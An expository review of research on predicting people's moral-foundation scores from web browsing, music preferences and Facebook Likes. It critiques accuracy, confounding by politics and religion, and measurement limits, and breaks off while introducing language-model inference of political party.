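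Kyle Messick and Blanca Aranda (2020), in *The role of moral reasoning & personality in explaining lyrical preferences*, asked metal fans what sort of lyrics they liked. Fans who preferred lyrics about human struggle scored higher on care, and those who preferred lyrics celebrating metal culture and unity scored higher on loyalty. Moral foundations explained some of the differences in taste that personality traits did not. This is encouraging for the theory, since an outsider might expect fans of one genre to be much alike. But the researchers used morals to explain tastes, and did not try to predict a new person's morals from their taste in lyrics.

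Messick and Aranda argue that fans seek out lyrics that fit morals they already have, and reject the old charge that the lyrics corrupt fans. Long and Eveland expect influence in both directions and say a single survey can't separate the two. A model can use a link between taste and values for prediction whichever came first.

### A month of browsing

Kalimeri and colleagues ran the largest of the direct tests. A marketing company recruited 7,633 Americans, who filled in the MFQ and were paid to let the researchers log their online activity for a month. Desktop web browsing was shared by 5,008 of them, and phone browsing and app use by the other 2,625. The sample resembled the American population much more closely than volunteers for a Facebook quiz usually do, although it underrepresented adults under 25 (3.4%, against 13% in the census) and Hispanic people (4.5%, against 17.8%). People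 who agree to have their browsing logged may also be unusual in ways that a census does not record.

To protect privacy, the researchers stored only each site's domain name, such as wikipedia.org, the number of visits and the time spent. They dropped anyone with fewer than 30 recorded domains because predictions for them were unstable. This left 4,781 desktop users and 2,406 phone users.

The researchers split the scores for each foundation at the median, labelling half of the participants "high" and half "low". They trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines several hundred decision trees, to tell the two groups apart. Each tree is built from a random selection of people and sites, and sorts people by a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether they visited a certain news site more than five times. Individual trees make many mistakes, but because these differ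 from tree to tree, averaging the predictions cancels out some of the errors. As in the 2013 study of Likes, the researchers tested each model only on people whose data they had not used to build it.

The best AUROC was 0.58 for fairness, 0.62 for care, 0.63 for loyalty, 0.66 for authority and 0.67 for purity, compared with 0.90 for gender. The logs therefore contained enough information to predict gender well, but not moral values.

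These are the best results from four kinds of data: desktop browsing, phone browsing, phone apps, and phone browsing and apps together. Picking the best of four slightly overstates how well the data predict moral foundations, because some of the differences between them are due to chance. The figure for purity came from phone apps, while desktop browsing gave 0.64. The figure for care came from desktop browsing, while the phone data gave at most 0.57.

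More of the same data might not have helped much. In a separate analysis of 1,210 people who had each visited at least 200 domains, Kalimeri and colleagues varied how many sites the model could use. Beyond a person's 40 or so most-visited sites, adding more made little difference to most predictions. The researchers still suggest that observing people for longer would improve accuracy, but their analysis gives more support to another of their suggestions, which is to record what people read and write on a site as well as the site's name.

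### From favourite genres to moral scores

The first of the three music studies, *Modelling Moral Traits with Music Listening Preferences and Demographics* (Preniqi, Kalimeri and Saitis, 2021), took its data from an online marketing survey of about 2,000 people in Canada rather than from online records. The researchers removed people who failed the MFQ's attention checks, which left 1,062. Each person had rated 13 genres from "strongly dislike" to "strongly like". The researchers again split each foundation at the median and trained a model made of decision trees.

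Models using only the 13 ratings had an AUROC of 0.56 for fairness, 0.57 for care, 0.61 for loyalty, 0.63 for authority and 0.69 for purity. The result for purity is slightly better than the one from a month of phone use. Much of it probably comes from the rating for Christian music, which correlated at 0.38 with purity and 0.26 with authority and was the most informative genre in the researchers' models. Liking country music also went with higher scores on all three binding foundations, and liking punk went with lower purity. When the researchers compressed the 13 ratings into five broad styles, one of which combined Christian music with country and folk, the AUROC for purity fell to 0.65.

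A recommender or advertiser would seldom have such ratings and would have to rely on what people had liked or played. A person who never mentions Christian music online may love it, hate it or never have heard any.

### From Likes to songs

*More than Words* (Preniqi, Kalimeri and Saitis, 2022) and *Soundscapes of morality* (Preniqi, Kalimeri and Saitis, 2023) both used Facebook Likes from LikeYouth, a Facebook app that ISI Foundation researchers launched in 2016, mainly in Italy. About 64,000 people entered the app, but fewer than 4,000 filled in the MFQ correctly. Of these, the researchers kept only people who had liked at least ten musicians, which left 1,386 in the 2022 study and 1,480 in the 2023 study. Because the data came from the same app, the second study extends the first but does not replicate it on new people.

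Preniqi and her colleagues started from the characteristics of the music, whereas the 2013 method for predicting personality started from a table of the pages each user had liked. The 2023 version of their procedure had five steps.

1. List the musicians whose pages each user had liked. Users had liked 35 on average.
2. Find each musician's five most popular songs, on the assumption that someone who likes a musician's page likes the hits. After the researchers had removed songs without English lyrics, 27,320 songs by 5,464 artists remained.
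3. Describe the lyrics of each song with 26 numbers. Some give the share of the lyrics devoted to each of four themes: romance, everyday life and time, profanity, and death, fear and violence. Others measure emotions such as joy, trust, fear and disgust. Five more come from a dictionary that rates words on each moral foundation from 1 (for example, "harm") to 9 ("care").
4. Describe the sound of each song with 107 numbers from the streaming service Spotify. Eleven cover general qualities such as tempo, loudness and how suitable the song is for dancing. The other 96 summarise its pitch and its timbre, which is the quality that makes a jazz quartet sound different from a rock band playing the same notes.
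5. Combine these numbers across all the songs for each user, and train a random forest to predict the user's MFQ scores from them.

Suppose a user has liked a dozen death metal bands. The procedure converts those Likes into about 60 songs, whose average scores for violence, fear and negative emotion would be high. In this sample, people who liked such music tended to score lower on the binding foundations, so the model would predict a low score for this user. People with high binding scores tended to like more popular artists and musicians with cheerful, danceable songs about love. People with high care and fairness scores tended to prefer gentler, more acoustic music.

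The 2022 study used only lyrics to describe the songs. Predicted and measured scores correlated at 0.05 for fairness, 0.12 for care, 0.19 for loyalty, and 0.25 for both authority and purity. For the three binding foundations combined, the correlation was 0.28. Preniqi and colleagues report confidence intervals that are usually only 0.01 wide. With 1,386 people, chance could easily move a correlation by 0.05 in either direction, so these intervals greatly understate the uncertainty. The correlation for fairness is hard to distinguish from zero.

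The 2023 study added the sound of the music, and the best correlations rose to those in the table below.

| | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.32 |
| Fairness | 0.13 | −0.03 to 0.29 |
| Loyalty | 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.43 |
| Purity | 0.29 | 0.13 to 0.43 |
| Individualising (care and fairness) | 0.18 | 0.02 to 0.33 |
| Binding (loyalty, authority and purity) | 0.33 | 0.16 to 0.46 |

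The interval for fairness includes zero, so on this evidence the model may not predict fairness at all. But these intervals are probably too wide. They are about as wide as one would expect from 148 people, the size of each of the ten groups on which the researchers tested the model in turn. With all 1,480 people, the interval around 0.13 would be roughly 0.08 to 0.18.

The correlations may be too high. Preniqi and colleagues tried four algorithms and many combinations of features, then reported the best model for each foundation. The more models a team tries, the more likely the best score is partly due to luck, which matters most where the real signal is weakest. Adding sound appeared to raise the correlation for fairness from 0.05 to 0.13, but part of that gain may be luck. A simple model using only age, gender, number of Likes and artist popularity had already reached 0.21 for the binding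 foundations.

Other features of the design would also have lowered accuracy. The procedure ignores who the musicians are, although two singers with similar songs may have very different fans. It assumes that a fan of a band likes its five biggest hits, and it ignores Likes for anything other than music. It also drops non-English songs, about a fifth of the total, and the Italian ones may have carried local clues about religion, region or class. A company with a user's complete record could probably do better, though these studies don't show by how much.

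Music does not predict personality much better. Preniqi and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Nave and colleagues that predicted the Big Five from Likes for musicians, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. A 2021 study by Anderson and colleagues, which they also cite, used Spotify listening records and reached 0.26 to 0.37. Compared with these correlations, the results for the binding foundations are ordinary, and those for care and fairness are poor. The Spotify study suggests that a record of what people play, and how often, may reveal more than a list of pages they have liked.

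### How often the guess would be right

Correlations and AUROCs are hard to compare with each other, and neither says directly how often a model would be right about a person. If predicted and measured scores both follow a bell curve, there is a simple conversion. The share of people who are above the median on both is $\tfrac{1}{4} + \arcsin(r)/2\pi$, and the share who are below the median on both is the same. Adding the two gives the chance that the model puts a person in the correct half:

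$$P(\text{correct half}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This figure is 50% at $r = 0$ and 100% at $r = 1$. It is 54% at 0.13, the result for fairness in the 2023 study, and 61% at 0.33, the result for the binding foundations. Even the best personality result from the 2013 study of Likes, 0.43 for openness, gives only 64%.

The browsing and genre studies reported AUROCs for scores split at the median. Under the same assumption, these are related to the correlation by

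$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{\sqrt{2}}$$

so an AUROC of 0.67 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, and one of 0.58 to about 0.18. The next table gives the published results, with the approximate share of people in the correct half in brackets. Real scores do not follow a perfect bell curve, so the percentages could be off by a point or so.

| | Browsing and apps, US (AUROC) | Genre ratings, Canada (AUROC) | Likes for musicians, mainly Italy (r) |
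|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.62 (59%) | 0.57 (55%) | 0.17 (55%) |
| Fairness | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (54%) | 0.13 (54%) |
| Loyalty | 0.63 (59%) | 0.61 (58%) | 0.23 (57%) |
| Authority | 0.66 (61%) | 0.63 (59%) | 0.28 (59%) |
| Purity | 0.67 (62%) | 0.69 (64%) | 0.29 (59%) |

A model that used Likes for musicians to sort 1,000 people into high and low would classify about 540 correctly on fairness and about 590 on purity, compared with 500 by random guessing. In the invented example of the care and purity appeals, a campaign had to classify 75% of readers correctly just to match the results of sending everyone the better message.

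A campaign could, however, write only to people with extreme predicted scores, about whom the model would be right more often. At a correlation of 0.33, about 73% of people in the top tenth of predicted scores would actually score above the median, compared with about 59% at a correlation of 0.13. An advertiser that wants a few thousand people with strong binding values, and does not mind missing most of the others, can therefore get some use from a model that is nearly worthless for judging any particular person.

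Noise in the questionnaire answers accounts for only a little of the weakness. Psychologists often estimate how noisy a scale is with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the scale's items agree and equals 1 for perfect agreement. In Kalimeri and colleagues' American sample, alpha ranged from 0.73 for loyalty and authority to 0.82 for purity. Dividing a correlation by the square root of alpha gives a rough estimate of what it would have been with a perfect scale. If the Italian answers were about as consistent, this correction would raise the 2023 results from 0.13 to 0.15 for fairness and from 0.29 to 0.32 for purity.

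### When values differ but interests do not

Another study of LikeYouth users illustrates why broad interests are a poor guide to moral values. *Unemployment through the Lens of Social Media* (Urbinati, Kalimeri and colleagues, 2020) compared employed and unemployed Italians under 45. It used data on Likes and values from the same people, but did not try to predict their values from their Likes.

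Unemployed people scored higher on the binding foundations than employed people. On a combined scale from 0 to 90, unemployed women averaged 50.5 and employed women 47.8, while unemployed men averaged 46.7 and employed men 44.4. The researchers then used software to find the main topics of the pages each group had liked, in a smaller sample of 842 people balanced for gender, region and number of Likes. The topics were largely the same. Pages about television and news were more prominent for the unemployed, and pages about non-profit organisations for the employed, but the differences beyond the first two topics were negligible.

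A gap as small as two or three points in 90 is unlikely to lead people to Like very different pages. Even people whose values differ on average may follow much the same mix of films, food, football and news. If Likes contain information about values, the choice of a particular singer or newspaper is probably more informative than a general interest in music or current affairs.

### Other kinds of values and other kinds of evidence

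Kalimeri and colleagues also tried to predict their participants' scores on a questionnaire about basic values, and the predictions were worse than those for moral foundations. The questionnaire uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's widely used list of ten values, including security, tradition, achievement, pleasure and benevolence. These are broad life goals, and many of them are not moral concerns. The AUROC was around 0.60 for most of the values, and the best was 0.63, for a group that combines security, conformity and tradition. According to Kalimeri and colleagues, the 2015 study in which computers judged personality better than friends also tried to predict Schwartz's values from Likes, but the scores were low and appeared only in its supplement.

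People's own words might be expected to predict their morals better than their taste in music does. Kennedy and colleagues (2021), in *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*, studied 107,798 Facebook posts by 2,691 English speakers who had also completed the MFQ. They first counted words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary. According to a summary in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), people who scored higher on care, fairness or purity used more of the matching words, but people who scored higher on loyalty or authority did not. An earlier conference abstract, *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2020), reported that people who scored higher on care and purity used more words for virtues, and that people who scored higher on authority used fewer words for vices.

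The researchers also tried methods that use all of a person's words, including topic models, which group words that tend to appear together. These methods explained significantly more of the differences in moral scores than the moral words did. The topics someone writes about, such as a church supper or a protest march, can apparently reveal more about their moral values than whether they use words like "loyal" or "cruel".

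One likely reason is that explicit moral language is rare. PsyPost's *Everyday talk contains less moral content than assumed study finds* reports on research in which people guessed that about a fifth of everyday talk was about morality. The share was 3.9% in recorded conversations, and only 2.2% of Facebook posts contained moral language. At that rate, someone who has written 40 posts, about the average in Kennedy and colleagues' sample, will have used moral language in roughly one of them. A model that looks only for moral words therefore has almost no data on most people.

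### Why binding values are easier to predict

In all three columns of the table above, authority and purity are easier to predict than care and fairness. Loyalty falls in between, though in the browsing study it is only slightly easier to predict than care. The gap has several possible explanations, and whether better data would close it depends on which are correct.

One explanation is that people differ less on care and fairness. Almost everyone says that cruelty and injustice matter, so there is less for a model to detect. In Long and Eveland's American survey, which used a scale from 0 to 5, care and fairness together averaged 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.78, while the binding foundations averaged 3.1 with a standard deviation of 0.92. In the Canadian study, when Preniqi and colleagues predicted exact scores instead of high or low, the model was off by an average of 3.3 points out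 of 30 for fairness and 4.9 for purity, even though it was much better at telling high from low on purity. The errors for fairness were smaller because people's scores were closer together.

But a narrow range of scores makes ranking people harder only if the questionnaire cannot measure the differences that remain. Kalimeri and colleagues' figures suggest that the care and fairness scales do measure consistent differences between people, with alphas of 0.76 and 0.74. Those are slightly higher than the alphas for loyalty and authority, which were nonetheless easier to predict. For care and fairness, the models could predict little of those differences from what people browsed or listened to.

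A better explanation is that binding values attach people to groups, and group membership can show up in data on what people browse and listen to. A person who scores high on purity, for example, is more likely to belong to a church, use a Bible app or listen to Christian music. People who score high on care have no equivalent institution. Some sign petitions or visit animal rescue sites, and Kalimeri and colleagues' models did use such visits, but many others look after an elderly parent or are kind to their colleagues, which a music service doesn't record. Preniqi and colleagues also suggest that people with strong binding values express them more readily through music. If this is right, the models may partly be detecting religion, age or politics rather than moral concern.

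An additional problem with fairness is that the original MFQ, unlike the MFQ-2, does not separate equality from proportionality. A trade unionist and a small businessman may both say that fairness is extremely relevant to right and wrong, but for opposite reasons, and they are unlikely to read the same websites. A model that has to predict a high score for both will have little shared browsing to learn from. A study using the MFQ-2 might find each kind of fairness easier to predict than the mixture.

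The gap also depends on the type of data. In the Facebook posts that Kennedy and colleagues studied, moral words gave some indication of users' concern for care and fairness but not for loyalty or authority. PsyPost reports that fairness accounted for nearly half of the moral content in Facebook posts, and care for nearly a third. People seem to reveal their group loyalties through what they follow and listen to, and their views on harm and injustice more through what they write. A model that uses both types of data might therefore predict all five foundations better than these studies did.

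From tastes and browsing alone, the river-cleanup charity could more reliably find readers who care about purity than readers who care about harm. It has less need to find the latter, since most people already score fairly high on care.

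## Whether the predictions capture values or only politics and background

Churchgoers and political conservatives tend to score high on authority, so a model that can identify either group will predict authority scores better than chance, even if nothing in its data reflects moral concern. Measuring what likes and media tastes add to this background information, which researchers call incremental prediction, would require comparing a model that uses only politics, religion and demographics with one that also uses likes and tastes. None of the four direct tests made this comparison.

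### From personality to values

Likes predict personality, and personality is related to morality, so it may seem to follow that Likes predict morality. But correlations shrink along a chain. Suppose Likes predict a trait with a correlation of $a$, the trait correlates with a moral foundation at $b$, and nothing else connects the two. Then Likes predict the foundation with a correlation of

$$r = a \times b$$

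If $a = 0.4$, roughly the accuracy of predictions of openness or extraversion from Likes, and $b = 0.3$, the product is only 0.12. A model with that accuracy would correctly place 54% of people above or below the median.

A model can also use several traits at once. Lewis and Bates, whose results Preniqi and colleagues summarise, found that people with high care and fairness scores tended to be more agreeable and more open. People with high binding scores tended to be less open, more extraverted and more conscientious. More neurotic people scored higher on both groups of foundations. If the traits are unrelated to one another, the routes combine as

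$$r = \sqrt{(a_1 b_1)^2 + (a_2 b_2)^2 + \dots}$$

If Likes predicted moral foundations only through personality, the expected accuracy would be about 0.18 for the individualising foundations and 0.22 for the binding ones. This estimate uses the 2013 study's accuracies for predicting personality from Likes and assumes a correlation of 0.3 for every link between a trait and a foundation. The 2023 study of Likes for musicians reached 0.18 and 0.33, so on these assumptions personality could account for all of the first result but not the second. The estimate also favours the personality explanation, because the 2013 model used every kind of Like, and Likes for musicians alone predict personality less well.

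A direct link can exceed the product because a Like may reflect something that none of the five traits covers. Two women may be equally open, sociable and orderly, but if one follows gospel choirs and the other follows drag performers, they probably differ on purity. Mathematically, the two known correlations leave the third almost unrestricted. It can lie anywhere between

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \quad \text{and} \quad ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

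which for 0.4 and 0.3 means anywhere from −0.75 to 0.99. Success at predicting personality is therefore hardly evidence either way about values, and researchers have to test values directly.

### The most informative sites and apps

Kalimeri and colleagues listed the ten sites or apps that their models relied on most for each foundation, and many are political or religious. On desktop computers, at least five of the ten sites that best separated people with binding values from those with individualising values were partisan: the liberal blog Daily Kos and the conservative outlets Fox News, CNSNews, MRCTV and The Blaze. On phones, the list included the Huffington Post, Fox News, a Bible app and the Mormon church's Gospel Library. Visits to NPR, the Huffington Post or the progressive site ThinkProgress predicted a low score for authority.

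A few of the signals look more like moral concern. Visits to The Animal Rescue Site pointed to high care, and visits to the petition site change.org pointed to high care and high fairness. Others are puzzling and may be due to chance in the sample. Use of the Papa John's pizza app pointed to low care, and visits to Marriott's hotel site pointed to high fairness.

Several of the signals also appear among the ten most informative for some fact about a person's background:

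| Site or app | Moral score it pointed to | Background it pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Bible app | High purity | African American |
| IFLScience, a popular science site | Low authority, low purity | Democrat |
| LinkedIn | Low purity | Postgraduate education |
| Snapchat | Low care | Aged 18 to 24 |
| Instagram | Low loyalty | Aged 18 to 24 |

The model may link Snapchat to lower ratings of care only because the youngest adults in the sample used Snapchat and also rated care lower. Using Snapchat is unlikely to make people callous.

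These lists are suggestive, but they can't settle the question. Kalimeri and colleagues ranked sites by how near the top of the decision trees they appeared. This ranking shows how heavily the model used a site, but not how much accuracy it would lose without that site, since other sites might carry the same information. A better test would have been to retrain the models without the news sites and religious apps, but the researchers don't report doing this. They also had each person's party on record, but don't report whether browsing data improved on predictions made from party alone.

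### How far politics could explain the predictions

Politics and moral foundations are linked, but the strength of the link varies. Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, pooled 89 samples with 33,804 people, and also analysed MFQ answers from 192,870 visitors to the research website YourMorals.org. The basic difference between liberals and conservatives held up, but the link looked stronger among the website's visitors than in the other samples, partly because of the visitors' interest in politics. It also varied between countries, between White and Black respondents, and between social and economic conservatism.

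The rule for indirect routes gives a rough test of whether politics alone could explain the browsing results. Kalimeri and colleagues' models distinguished Democrats from Republicans with an AUROC of 0.70, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44, and predicted authority with an AUROC of 0.66, equivalent to about 0.35. If party were the only connection between browsing and authority, party and authority would have to correlate at about 0.8 (0.35 divided by 0.44). The required correlation is probably higher, because leaving out independents, a quarter of the sample, makes party easier to predict. American liberals and conservatives differ on authority, but much less than a correlation that high would require.

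The browsing records must therefore contain information about something besides party, though not necessarily about morality. A Bible app reveals a user's religion, and a habit of reading Fox News may reveal how conservative a Republican is, which a party label doesn't.

A full record of Likes predicts politics much better. The 2013 model distinguished between the parties' supporters with an AUROC of 0.85, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.74. If politics correlates with authority at 0.4, a plausible figure for Americans, such a model could predict authority at about 0.30 from politics alone. Preniqi and colleagues got 0.28 from Likes for musicians, so a company could match the published results with a model that detected only politics.

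Musical taste seems to reveal less about politics than some other kinds of Likes do. In *What's Not to Like?*, Praet, Guess and colleagues (2022) linked the survey answers of 1,230 Americans to their Facebook Likes and measured how ideologically alike each page's fans were, across more than 5,000 pages. Fans of partisan news outlets, opinion leaders and pages about religion or identity tended to share an ideology. Fans of pages about music, food and sport mostly did not, although earlier surveys had suggested that such tastes divide along political lines.

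People with strong views and an interest in political news were more likely to like one-sided pages, even in categories unrelated to politics. Lifestyle Likes may therefore indicate politics most clearly for people who have already made their politics obvious in other ways.

If this holds outside the United States, a model based only on musicians is less likely than one based on browsing to be detecting party support. The Canadian survey supports this, since Preniqi and colleagues found that liking Christian music correlated at 0.38 with purity but at only 0.12 with supporting the Conservatives. Even if every Conservative had scored high on purity, party support could account for at most 0.12 of the 0.38.

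Religion is a much better candidate, but none of the Canadian models included it. Saroglou and Craninx (2021) pooled 45 studies of religiousness and the moral foundations and found that religiousness is linked more to moral righteousness than to care. If religion explains why fans of Christian music score high on purity, a charity that already knows who goes to church would learn little more about their values from their playlists.

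### What tastes add to background

A prediction can be accurate and still add almost nothing. Let $r_1$ be the correlation between a prediction from Likes and the measured value, $r_2$ the correlation between politics and the value, and $r_{12}$ the correlation between the prediction and politics. Together, the prediction and politics account for this share of the variation in the value:

$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2\,r_1 r_2 r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

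The published result for the binding foundations is $r_1 = 0.33$, so the prediction alone accounts for 11% of the variation in them. If politics correlates with those foundations at 0.5, politics alone accounts for 25%. If the prediction also correlates with politics at 0.5, the two together account for 25.9%, so Likes add less than one percentage point. If an equally accurate prediction correlates with politics at only 0.1, the total is 33%, and Likes add eight points.

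The 2023 music study comes closest to measuring this. Preniqi and colleagues compared their full models with a baseline that used age, gender, the number of pages a user had liked and the popularity of the artists. The baseline's predictions correlated with measured scores at 0.08 for care, 0.09 for fairness, 0.19 for loyalty, 0.21 for authority and 0.20 for purity. For the three binding foundations combined, the correlation was 0.21, compared with 0.33 for the full model. The baseline would put about 57 in 100 people in the correct half on binding values, and the full model about 61.

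The gain is probably not due to chance, even though the published confidence intervals for those two correlations overlap (0.06 to 0.37 and 0.16 to 0.46). With 1,480 people, a gap of 0.12 is about three and a half times its standard error, even if we pessimistically assume that the researchers tested the two models on different people. The gap for fairness, 0.04, is barely larger than its standard error and could easily be due to chance or to the researchers choosing the best of many models.

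The lyrics and sound of people's favourite music thus seem to provide information about binding values that age and gender do not. Whether they add anything beyond politics and religion is unknown, because the baseline included neither. Preniqi and colleagues mention religion, culture and socio-economic status as factors they left out.

Two other faults in the baseline have opposite effects on how much music appears to add. Because 47% of the users had not given their age, the researchers used a model of their Likes to guess whether they were under 25. That model had an AUROC of 0.79, so many of the guesses were wrong. A company with accurate ages would start from a stronger baseline and gain less from music. But the baseline also included the number of Likes and the popularity of the artists, which are cultural traces themselves, so a baseline of age and gender alone might have been weaker.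 When the researchers used only people who had given their age, predictions were similar for the binding foundations and slightly worse for the individualising ones.

Preniqi and colleagues included politics in the Canadian study but added it in an unhelpful order. They began with ratings of 13 musical genres and then added facts about each person. The table gives the AUROC at each stage.

| | Genres only | Plus age and gender | Plus education | Plus party |
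|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Fairness | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Loyalty | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Authority | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Purity | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Binding | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Adding age, gender, education and party to the music model improved its predictions only slightly, and the researchers took this as a sign of how much music alone can explain. But the genre ratings already contained a good deal of information about age, which in this sample correlated at −0.38 with liking rap and with liking punk, and at 0.25 with liking folk. When two sources of information overlap, the one added second improves the model only by what the first lacks. A persuader who already has the background facts needs to know how much music adds to them, but the researchers report no model that uses those facts without music.

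Adding party at the last stage improved the predictions little, except perhaps for fairness, where the score varied by about 0.04 between test groups anyway. Preniqi and colleagues also say that music predicted moral values better than political leanings did. They base this on how much each predictor contributed to a model containing all of them, but such measures are unreliable when predictors overlap.

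In Long and Eveland's American survey, moral values explained about another 1% of the variation in musical taste after controlling for religion. This is the best evidence that some link remains after such controls, but the survey's controls did not include politics.

### How well the questionnaire measures values

Random error in MFQ scores lowers every correlation with them. The standard formula for this effect, called attenuation, is

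$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\rho_x \, \rho_y}$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). To find the ceiling for a model, imagine one that knows each person's true score exactly. Its own reliability is 1, so the highest correlation it can reach is the square root of the questionnaire's reliability.

In Kalimeri and colleagues' sample, Cronbach's alpha for authority was 0.73, which limits the correlation between predictions and measured scores to $\sqrt{0.73} = 0.85$. A model at that limit would place about 83% of people in the correct half of the measured scores. For purity, with an alpha of 0.82, the limit is 0.91, or about 86% of people. The actual models scored 54% to 64%, far below both percentages.

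The same study also measured Schwartz's basic values, using scales that varied more in reliability. Alpha was 0.86 for achievement and 0.60 for tradition, yet the two were about equally hard to predict, with best AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.60. This suggests that noise in the scales was not the main obstacle to prediction.

Alpha is calculated from answers given on a single occasion, so it doesn't show whether people's outlook changes later. This matters because Likes build up over many years, while the questionnaire is answered once. If people's scores today correlated at 0.6 with their scores five years ago, a record that matched the old scores perfectly would correlate with today's scores at only 0.6.

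A scale can also be consistent while measuring something other than what its name suggests. For one of the MFQ's purity items, respondents rate how relevant it is whether someone acted in a way that God would approve of. An atheist who is easily disgusted and values self-restraint will rate that item low, while a relaxed churchgoer may rate it high. When a Bible app predicts purity scores, that may be partly because it predicts answers to questions about religion.

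Comparisons between groups are therefore risky. Castilla-Estévez cites two papers by Davis and colleagues. The 2017 paper reports that the purity scale works differently for religious and non-religious people, and the 2016 paper reports that the expected pattern of moral foundations does not replicate well in Black samples. A purity score of 20 may thus mean different things for a Baptist and an atheist, but a model trained on both will treat the two scores as the same.

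Differences between countries raise a similar difficulty. Castilla-Estévez points out that Kivikangas and colleagues relied mainly on American samples. To address this gap, *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* reports a separate meta-analysis of studies from other countries.

The MFQ-2 may reduce some of these problems, but it asks different questions, so companies and researchers can't convert old scores into new ones. To train a model that predicts MFQ-2 scores, they need people who have taken the test and will share data on their likes and media tastes. These people have been much harder to recruit since outsiders lost access to Facebook Likes.

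### Other countries and later years

A model that works in one place may fail in another because the signals differ. A model can infer a good deal about an American from their use of Gospel Library or Fox News, but few Italians use either. Signals can also disappear over time. ThinkProgress, one of the signs of low concern for authority in the browsing study, closed in 2019, so models can no longer use new visits to it as a signal.

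The Italian study analysed only songs with English lyrics. Preniqi and colleagues take the large share of English songs in their data as a sign that these users regularly listened to such music, but an Italian who loves an American metal band may not follow the words. A link between violent lyrics and low binding scores could then come from the sound, the band's image or the kind of people who attend its concerts. In a country where fans understand the lyrics, the link might be stronger, weaker or absent.

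Likes also go out of date. Few people remove old ones, so a 35-year-old woman may still appear to be a fan of the bands she liked at 19. Preniqi and colleagues acknowledge that Likes may give only a snapshot of someone's interests.

Fewer than half of the Facebook users in Praet and colleagues' survey agreed to share their data, and those who did were slightly more liberal and more politically engaged than the rest. Political interest seems to strengthen the link between politics and moral foundations, so a model trained on volunteers like these may look more accurate than it would be for the general public.

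Shared accounts and computers further reduce the accuracy of predictions. If a husband and wife use one laptop equally, its browsing history mixes both people's habits. If those habits are unrelated, a correlation of 0.35 with one person's values would fall to about 0.25 (0.35 divided by $\sqrt{2}$). Couples usually share some habits and values, so the real drop would be smaller.

### When a proxy is enough

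The difference between values and background matters to a psychologist, but a persuader may not care why a prediction works. If the river-cleanup charity's model finds people who care about purity only because it finds churchgoers, the charity's appeal for donations, which describes the river as sacred, still reaches people who care about purity.

This is a good reply as far as it goes, but it implies that the model is often unnecessary. Suppose again that politics correlates with a binding foundation at 0.4. A charity that knew each reader's politics would place 63% of them in the correct half, about as many as the best model in any of the direct tests. Many American states make party registration available to campaigns, and a charity can ask readers about their politics in a survey. Guessing politics from browsing and then values from that guess would give a correlation of about 0.18 and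 place only 56% correctly.

The proxy is most useful to someone who has data on people's tastes and little else, such as a music service that knows what its users play but not how they vote. A model that captured only politics and religion would still be informative to that service.

However, a proxy is systematically wrong about people who differ from others in their group, such as a conservative who is indifferent to purity or a devout liberal. It may also be wrong more often for some groups than for others. Politics and moral foundations are linked differently among Black and White Americans, so a charity that searched readers of conservative news for people who value purity would probably miss many devout Black Democrats.

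## What language models can infer about a user's values

A language model can guess someone's values from a list of favourite bands, without the table of Likes and thousands of completed questionnaires that earlier methods needed. No published study appears to have checked such guesses against people's MFQ scores. The available evidence comes from models guessing people's political party, age or personality, with results ranging from fairly good to no better than chance.

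### Guessing without a training sample

In the 2013 study of Likes, the links between pages and traits came entirely from volunteers who had shared their Likes and taken a personality test. A language model instead learns such links from an enormous amount of training text, including fan forums, reviews, and jokes about people who drink lattes. Its developers train it to predict the next word, and because the text often connects tastes with types of people, learning these connections improves its predictions. Researchers use the term zero-shot inference for guessing a person's traits this way, without any worked examples.

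A model built on Likes can't infer anything from a band that nobody in its training sample had liked. A language model can, if people have written about the band online. It can also use remarks that don't fit into a table, such as "I only go to church for the choir". But when it infers the values of metal fans, for example, it draws on what people write about them, including outsiders who dislike them, rather than on the fans' own questionnaire answers, which a model built on Likes uses.

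### Party from ordinary conversation

Lee and colleagues tested how well two language models could tell Democrats from Republicans by their writing on other subjects. The models, both now several generations old, were OpenAI's GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

Some of the texts came from Debate.org, where 3,511 users had stated their party and posted 22,265 arguments. The others came from Reddit, where users don't state a party, so the researchers chose 2,000 people whose comments had been popular in one of two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats, and labelled them by forum. They collected up to 100 recent comments by each person from elsewhere on the site, and 1,992 of the people had usable text.

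For each text, the model had to name a party and state its confidence from 1 to 5. A text was either one user's side of a debate or everything a user had posted in one Reddit forum. Lee and colleagues scored the guesses with F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy. For Republicans, precision ($P$) is the share of people labelled Republican who really are, and recall ($R$) is the share of actual Republicans whom the model labels correctly:

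$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The researchers averaged this figure with the equivalent one for Democrats. Because the two groups are about the same size, the average is close to the share of correct guesses. Random guessing gives 0.5.

GPT-4o did only slightly better than that on single non-political texts, so the researchers pooled the guesses about each person. Suppose a user has written about five subjects, and the model returns these guesses:

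| Subject | Guess | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Football | Democrat | 1 |
| Woodworking | Democrat | 1 |
| Video games | Democrat | 2 |
| Pickup trucks | Republican | 2 |
| Church | Republican | 5 |

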